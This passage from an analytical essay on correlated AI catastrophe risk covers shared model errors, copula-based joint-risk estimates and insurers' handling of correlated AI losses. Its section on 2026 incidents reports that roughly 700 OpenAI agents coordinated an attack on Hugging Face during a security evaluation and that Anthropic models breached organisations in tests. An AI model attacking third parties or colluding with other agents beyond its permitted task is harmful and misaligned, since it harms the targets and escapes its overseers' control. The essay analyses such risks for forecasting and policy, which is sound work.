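Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern as a common shock, because the grader would mark every correct model wrong. The copula with a separate correlation for each pair predicts between seven and eight joint failures, so about ten wrong entries among the 330 would explain the whole excess. That many errors is plausible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tests numerical estimates on other data, reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly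 wrong, although they were not the main source of shared error there. Chen found a similar excess on programming problems, but with only five joint failures among 63 problems.

The test format also mattered. Chen gave the models the same 79 science questions in two forms. With multiple choice, every question had at least one model that answered it correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same 10 questions. A large group of models guessing among four options will almost never all be wrong, so multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure on real tasks, most of which don't come with a list of answers.

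Kohli provides a small direct test of the most relevant question here, whether dependence rises as cases get harder or rarer. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 independent votes. This implies an average correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 over all items, so errors were less correlated on easy items. But easy items also differ less from one another in difficulty, which lowers the correlation even if the relationship between the models stays the same. Stock market correlations fall in quiet months for the same reason.

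A proper test would grade failures by severity, or cases by rarity, and check whether the conditional probability of a second failure levels off or keeps falling as the threshold rises. None of these studies does that, but some suggest where to look for a common cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, the errors in one model's repeated answers were almost uncorrelated once the average error for that question and run was removed. Removing only the question's average left correlations of up to 0.65, because some models' runs used different prompts. On three of the four data sets, combining 14 or 15 different models barely reduced the average bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. A question therefore pushes many models' errors in the same direction, rather like a good or bad state of a market.

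### Capability gains, competition and overloaded institutions

A sudden capability gain could make AI more useful to attackers and harder to control before anyone had updated the safeguards. Kolt and colleagues give examples of abilities improving abruptly. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few demonstrations, which earlier models of similar design could not. OpenAI's o3 later solved over 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 2% for previous models. These cases support the claim that abilities can jump. They don't establish that the dangers on several routes to catastrophe jump at the same time, which nobody appears to have measured.

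If more capable models make fewer errors but share more of them, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, gradual gains in capability make single failures rarer but increase the proportion of remaining failures that are joint, though total risk could still fall.

The evidence on competitive pressure is mostly theoretical. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm adopts the shared algorithm because it would lose by refusing. Hatmi argues similarly that a firm gives up a short-term advantage if it spends money on keeping its employees' judgment independent of AI. Kolt and colleagues say that commercial incentives may lead companies to deploy systems without sufficient safeguards. Direct evidence would be several developers shortening their safety tests in the same months, followed by failures of different kinds. A general sense that the industry is racing is much weaker evidence,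 because competition can be constant, and constant pressure makes each route to catastrophe more likely without making the routes coincide.

Institutions such as regulators and security teams would be a shared defence against AI failures, like one rescue service for ten towns, so several failures at once could overload them. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators are always short of information about AI and that manual oversight may not work at the scale required. They don't report how close any regulator or security team is to its limit.

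There is somewhat more evidence about how well individual people would guard against AI failures. Hatmi cites a preprint study of 1,372 participants in which 79.8% followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Reviewers who did the same would repeat the system's errors instead of catching them. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences count as four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. People who defer to the same model would lose much of that advantage.

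Hatmi also simulates a firm of 200 employees who use AI. Average errors fall by 38%, but losses in the worst quarters rise by 56%. Hatmi assumes that in 8% of quarters, the AI becomes less reliable just as outside conditions get worse. The simulation shows how a firm could improve on average while becoming more fragile, but it doesn't show whether real firms face such quarters.

### The incidents of 2026

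Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

That number alone is weak evidence about whether the agents' decisions were dependent. If each agent had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, about 700 would still have joined. Dependence would become visible only if the event could be repeated. With independent agents, the number joining would nearly always be between about 670 and 730, whereas strongly dependent agents might almost all join on one occasion and almost none on another. There are good reasons to expect dependence, since the agents came from one developer, worked in the same evaluation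 and, according to METR, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But the event provides only one observation for a study of joint failure, even though about 700 agents joined.

Other developers had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Meta and Google each had an incident in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular.

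These cases look like a cluster partly because they became public together. Several events from between April and July were disclosed between July and September. If the first disclosure leads other companies to search their records, incidents spread evenly over many months can all reach the news within weeks. Anyone studying whether failures occur together therefore needs to know when the events happened and how many evaluations passed without incident. If developers ran far more security tests in the spring than before, they would probably have had more incidents even at a constant rate per test.

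The two incidents in Irregular's tests suggest a common factor, since one contractor's methods could affect several developers. But with only two cases, it is hard to distinguish a common factor from chance, particularly if the firm tests models for much of the industry. Every incident here also arose in testing or evaluation. The incidents may be evidence about whether safeguards fail together at different companies, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a failure of control would coincide with a war or a biological attack.

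### How one crisis can lower other risks

Reactions to one crisis can also make other catastrophes less likely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

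A pause of this kind can lower the risk from several routes at once, because a common factor links them. Slower training delays abilities that would help both a misaligned system and a human attacker, and tighter security makes both model theft and escape harder.

How much the pauses achieved is unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the August measures and the release that followed. The company began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (September 2026) reports that the company had another incident on 20 September and had announced a broader pause by 25 September. This could be evidence that developers respond each time, or that the first response didn't fix the problem. Postponing a dangerous system by two weeks lowers the risk very little unless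 people use the time to improve the safeguards.

It also matters whether the reaction follows a warning or a catastrophe. Suppose misuse and misalignment each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a misuse catastrophe would come first.

| Reaction | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 19% |
| A misuse catastrophe halves the later chance of a misalignment catastrophe | 0.5% | 19% |
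| An earlier near miss halves both chances | 0.25% | 9.75% |

A reaction to the first catastrophe comes too late to reduce the chance of at least one. If a single catastrophe would be final, only reactions to lesser events help. The companies' reactions in the summer of 2026 are encouraging because they followed incidents that were far from catastrophic.

One catastrophe may prevent another. A war that destroyed data centres and chip factories could stop anyone from building a system powerful enough to escape control. If misalignment led to human extinction, no one would be left to cause a later catastrophe through misuse. The probability of both happening could then be very small even though the same conditions made each likely, and preventing the first might leave time for the second. A low rate of joint catastrophes in a scenario therefore does not show that the underlying dangers are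 independent.

Reactions to one failure can also make another more likely. A government that blames a rival for an AI attack might speed up its own military programme, and staff who are investigating one incident have less time to watch for others. Whether reactions raise or lower the joint risk overall may depend on the length of the period considered. A shared cause or an overloaded defence can produce several failures within days, before anyone has changed anything, while pauses and new rules can take effect over months. The routes could therefore be positively dependent within a week and negatively dependent over a decade, so estimates with opposite signs may not conflict if they cover different periods.

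### Which observations would help

The case for joint failure would be stronger if incidents on different routes clustered by date of occurrence, after adjusting for the amount of testing. It would also be stronger if many models failed the same safety tests more often than their pairwise correlations imply, as Chen found for mathematics, and if the excess remained after the answer key was checked for errors. For overloaded institutions, the most useful data would be the workload of regulators and security teams, because a growing backlog would be visible before the first breakdown.

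If the opposing view is right, other kinds of incidents should become rarer in the months after a serious one and stay rare once training resumes. The view would also gain support if pauses regularly lasted until developers had tested new safeguards, or if newer models had more varied failures than older ones. A fall in reported incidents would not be enough to support it, since companies facing investigation may disclose less.

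Even good records of minor incidents would be weak evidence about catastrophes. If a minor incident needs only one safeguard to fail and a catastrophe needs many, two routes to catastrophe could have unrelated minor incidents but strongly related catastrophes. The opposite is also possible, because a component shared by both routes could cause minor incidents in each and play no part in anything worse.

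Incident data could also take decades to show whether extreme failures tend to occur together. Suppose a researcher scores two routes to catastrophe every week by the severity of their incidents and wants to tell a Gaussian copula from a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, both with a correlation of 0.5. Using only the worst 5% of weeks on one route, the researcher would need about 150 such weeks, or nearly 60 years of data, to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The copulas differ much more at the one-in-a-thousand level, but a week that severe comes only once in about 19 years. AI systems will have changed greatly long before there is enough data at either level.

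## Estimating joint AI risk when the tail dependence is unknown

Even in finance, where exchanges record prices every day, analysts can rarely determine from the data how strong dependence is in the extremes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have far less data, and the event they forecast either happens or doesn't, which creates a problem that stock analysts don't have. These forecasters can still calculate upper and lower limits for the total risk, test how much it changes under different assumptions, and state their assumptions about a crisis.

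### Ten extreme observations

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 observations of two losses. The first loss is in its worst 1% in ten of them, and in three of those ten the second is too. The estimated conditional probability is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. This rules out independence, which would make the probability 1%, but it can't distinguish a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5, which implies 13%, from a t copula with the same correlation and 4 degrees of freedom, which implies 29%.

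Even a count of zero joint extremes would not have ruled out the t copula, because the interval would still reach 31%. Ruling out the Gaussian would take at least five joint extremes, and the chance of getting that many is only about 13% if the t copula is correct. To tell the two apart reasonably reliably, the analyst would need about 42 extreme observations, or 4,200 observations in total, which is about 17 years of daily prices even if each day were independent of the day before.

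The analyst could instead fit a copula to all 1,000 observations. This often distinguishes a t copula from a Gaussian, because the two also differ among milder outcomes. But any conclusion about the extremes is then valid only if one formula describes both ordinary and extreme conditions, which the analyst doesn't know. The record may also not contain the shock that matters most, as with the fire that disabled both pumps.

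### Copulas for events that happen or do not

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous marginals, so it does not guarantee one for catastrophes modelled as events that either happen or don't. Suppose misalignment and misuse each have a 5% probability of causing a catastrophe, and the probability of both is 1.2%. The probability of neither is then 91.2%. Any copula with C(0.95, 0.95) = 0.912 fits these figures, whatever its values elsewhere.

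A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with θ at about 1.19 both meet this condition. The Gaussian copula has a tail dependence coefficient of zero and the Gumbel copula has one of 0.21, yet they give the same probability for every combination of the two events. No record of which catastrophes happened, however long, could therefore show which copula was right.

The choice of copula matters once the marginal probabilities change. Suppose better safeguards mean that only more extreme conditions cause a catastrophe, so each route's probability falls to 0.5%. Under the Gaussian copula, the probability of a misuse catastrophe given a misalignment catastrophe falls from 24% to 10%. Under the Gumbel copula, it falls only to 21%, so the probability of both catastrophes is about twice as high as under the Gaussian.

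Tail dependence therefore has a meaning for catastrophes only if they are the extreme values on some underlying scale. Credit models use the value of a company's assets, which analysts can infer roughly from its share price. For AI, the scale might be the severity of the harm or the stress on the safeguards, but nobody has a price series for either. Severity also has a maximum, human extinction. If extinction has a 1% chance, the threshold cannot move further into the tail than the worst 1% of outcomes. However, a forecaster can use the conditional probability at the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe instead of the limit.

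The copulas used here also describe a fixed pattern of dependence, while AI models and institutions keep changing. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* points out that an insurer may inspect an AI system at the start of a policy and find it behaving differently a week later. Perrier suggests refitting the distributions borrowed from similar technologies as data on AI arrive, and testing whether the chosen form still fits. This should work for common outcomes, but the test would rarely detect a change in the extremes until several extreme events had happened.

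Using only recent data excludes out-of-date conditions but leaves the estimates noisy, a trade-off Gomes (2026) describes in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, a paper on pricing software subscriptions. A data window short enough to be current may contain no joint extremes.

### Bounds without a dependence assumption

If three routes each have a 5% probability of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.15, however the routes depend on one another. In 1,000 possible futures there are 150 catastrophes to distribute, 50 from each route. Three arrangements give the limits:

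| Arrangement | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routes never coincide | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Every catastrophe comes in a pair | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| The routes always coincide | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore between 5% and 15%, the probability of at least two is at most 7.5%, and the probability of all three is at most 5%. The 7.5% limit holds because each future with two or more catastrophes accounts for at least two of the 150 catastrophes, so there can be at most 75 such futures.

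The limits can be tighter when the probabilities are unequal. If the routes have probabilities of 10%, 1% and 1%, the probability of at least two catastrophes is at most 2%, because any two must include at least one of the rarer routes.

Partial knowledge narrows some ranges more than others. Suppose the forecaster estimates that any two of the three 5% routes have a 1% probability of both occurring. The probability of at least one catastrophe must then be between 12% and 13%, but the probability of all three could still be anything from 0 to 1%.

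For larger problems, such as the total loss from dozens of risks, the limits seldom have a simple formula. Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf developed the rearrangement algorithm to estimate them numerically. It lists the possible values of each loss in a column and repeatedly reorders the columns so that large values in one column line up with small totals across the others. Applied to the worst part of each distribution, this gives an approximate upper limit on the loss that the total exceeds with a given small probability.

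These limits assume the marginal probabilities are right. If each could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be from 2% to 30%. Someone who mainly cares about that probability would usually learn more from better marginal estimates than from studying the dependence.

### The same routes under several copulas

The bounds include arrangements that few people would find plausible, such as routes that always coincide. A forecaster can better estimate the likely range by recalculating under several copulas. In the next table, each route again has a 5% probability. The last five rows all have a Kendall's rank correlation of one third, so a forecaster who knew only that number could not choose between them. The Clayton copula has tail dependence at one end only, and the table includes it in both orientations.

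| Dependence between the three routes | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.2 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.09% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.8 | 9.3% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 11.8% | 2.7% | 0.50% |
| t with 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 10.8% | 3.3% | 0.88% |
| Gumbel | 10.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
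| Clayton, tail dependence among severe outcomes | 9.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Clayton, tail dependence among mild outcomes | 13.6% | 1.3% | 0.06% |

Among the copulas with the same rank correlation, the probability of at least one catastrophe ranges from 9.0% to 13.6%, while the probability of all three varies by a factor of about 27. Uncertainty about the copula is therefore a modest problem if any one catastrophe would be final, but a serious problem if only all three together would be.

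Replacing the Gaussian copula with the t copula has a smaller effect here than changing the Gaussian correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. A forecaster who tries several copulas but only one level of correlation will therefore get too narrow a range. The range also isn't a confidence interval, because statisticians mostly chose these copulas for their convenient formulas and the true dependence may be unlike any of them. Only the bounds hold for every form of dependence.

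### Probabilities for each state of the world

A third method is to model the common factor itself, as the earlier example with a crisis state did. For yes-or-no events this avoids the need to choose a copula, because the states and the probabilities within them determine every joint probability. The steps are:

1. Describe a few states of the world that people could recognise afterwards, such as a jump in AI capability during a confrontation between major powers.
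2. Give each state a probability.
3. Estimate each route's chance of leading to catastrophe within each state.
4. Average over the states, compare the results with separately estimated marginal probabilities, and revise whichever seems less well supported.
5. Repeat the calculation with different values for the doubtful inputs.

The last step can change the answer a great deal, even with every marginal probability still at 5%. If a crisis has a 10% probability and raises each route's chance of catastrophe to 30%, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 12.4% and the probability of all three is 0.27%. If the crisis has a 5% probability and raises each route's chance to 90%, those probabilities are 6.5% and 3.6%.

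This leaves at least as much uncertainty as before, but it is easier to argue about. Experts may well have an opinion on whether a laboratory could keep its security checks running during a war, while few have one on the degrees of freedom of a t copula. A state can also raise one risk and lower another. For example, strict military control of AI laboratories might reduce misuse by terrorists while making AI-driven conflict more likely. A copula with the same correlation for every pair of routes could not represent this.

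Asking forecasters directly for conditional probabilities helps check whether their estimates are consistent. If two routes each have a 5% probability, the chance of the first given the second must equal the chance of the second given the first. A forecaster who gives 40% for one and 10% for the other has contradicted themselves. Touzet and colleagues also recommend testing the calibration of experts who answer such questions.

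The method has two main weaknesses. It leaves out states nobody thought of, and its simplest version misses contagion because it treats the routes as independent within each state. Adding contagion requires estimating how each catastrophe would change the chance of the next, and nobody has measured those numbers either.

### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

Insurers deal with this problem for much smaller losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 0.1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $25 million. If instead a flaw in a shared AI model makes all the clients claim together, one year in 1,000, the expected total is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year the flaw appears.

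Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list independence of losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that reliance on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem, because one failure could produce claims from many insurers' clients at once. They relied on what insurers say publicly, which may differ from actual contracts.

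In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap*.

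Standard wording followed in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes one form that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so this number doesn't show how many policies contain one.

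These exclusions are only weak evidence that insurers expect AI losses to be correlated. A form that excludes every injury from generative AI excludes a single defamatory chatbot answer as well as a failure that hits thousands of firms. Insurers may be worried about lawsuits or about how courts will read old policies. An exclusion limited to widespread events would be stronger evidence. The Marketing AI Institute reports such an exclusion at Chubb, which insures some AI risks but not incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients.

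Another response is to limit the size of a claim. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and quotes the head of the AI insurer Testudo as saying that cover in the billions does not exist. A limit caps the loss from one client, but many clients could still claim together if they depend on the same model, so insurers also need to know how many do.

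PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that never mention it, and that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as a way to sell new products.

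The insurance market has not moved entirely towards excluding AI risks. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", that there had been very few losses so far, and that the industry needed to understand better how the risks add up (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). In cyber insurance, exclusions that would deny cover to the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face were still not widespread in December, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

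*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports on a study by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen. The study distinguishes losses that spread through concentration, where many firms rely on one provider, from losses that spread through correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision rules. An insurer can reduce concentration by counting how many clients use each provider, but correlation may not appear in any list of suppliers. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is better evidence of what one insurer is worried about than of how AI systems fail.

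One suggestion is that governments and insurers may need to share very large losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for correlated AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. A backstop changes who pays after a disaster, but it makes the disaster less likely only if the government attaches safety conditions.

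Insurers have mostly responded to unknown dependence by reducing their exposure instead of estimating the dependence. Their actions also concern losses that would leave someone alive to pay for them. These actions provide some evidence about failures of shared infrastructure, but almost none about whether misalignment would coincide with a war.

### Calibration from outages

Gomes proposes a way to estimate unknown tail dependence for companies that sell AI and other software for a fixed fee with a cap on usage. The paper's "catastrophes" are shocks that raise the cost of serving many customers at once, such as a newly discovered attack that spreads through AI tools and makes each request more expensive. Gomes says there are too few past losses to estimate tail dependence directly, so it can only be estimated from similar events, such as cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and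 faulty releases of new models.

Gomes makes the proposal in a single sentence and does not carry it out. The paper also wrongly lists the Gaussian copula among those that produce tail dependence. To try the proposal, one could record how badly each cloud provider failed each week, then count how often two providers had one of their worst weeks at the same time. Ten years of records would include only about five weeks in each provider's worst 1%. Adding providers would help less than it seems, because one faulty update can affect many of them and still be only one event.

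Data on outages could still help to estimate the risk of infrastructure failure, because they would show how far a failure spreads among firms with a common supplier and how long recovery takes. They would be much less useful for estimating the risk of misuse, since attackers choose their timing and may strike when defenders are busy. They also could not show how strongly one route to an AI catastrophe depends on another, because all the outages would be the same general kind of failure.

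### The objection from false precision

One objection is that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. A figure such as 0.88% for a triple catastrophe suggests knowledge that nobody has, and people may keep using it after they forget where it came from. The mortgage case supports this worry. Standard & Poor's kept its correlation of about 0.3 after subprime mortgages had come to dominate the pools, and banks kept using the Gaussian copula after their own modellers had criticised it.

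Leaving out dependence still amounts to choosing a number for it. A forecaster who multiplies three 5% probabilities together has assumed independence. The result, 0.0125%, is just as precise as an estimate that includes dependence, and it is lower than every other figure for a triple catastrophe in the table of copulas. A forecaster who adds the three probabilities to get 15% has assumed that the routes never coincide. Even someone who makes no calculation has to decide how much to spend on preparing for several catastrophes at once, and that decision implies some view of how likely they are.

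This reply is right, but it only shows that independence needs a defence like any other assumption. It doesn't justify a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. The sensible compromise is to publish a heavily rounded range with the assumptions behind it. A forecaster could say that, if the marginal probabilities are right, the chance of a catastrophe through at least one of the three routes is between 5% and 15%, and probably around 10%. For the chance that all three happen, the example supports little more than "below 5%, and quite possibly near 1%".

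A range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government would pay for an emergency measure if the probability of a triple catastrophe were above 0.1%. Five of the eight rows in the table would justify the measure, but the independence row would not. At a threshold of 3%, none of the rows would justify it, although the bounds allow a probability above 3%. More work on the dependence is worthwhile mainly when plausible assumptions lead to different decisions.

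Some decisions don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to show that it can shut down its systems when the public internet, its main cloud provider and its usual staff are all unavailable. The test would apply whether such a crisis was expected once in 50 years or once in 5,000.
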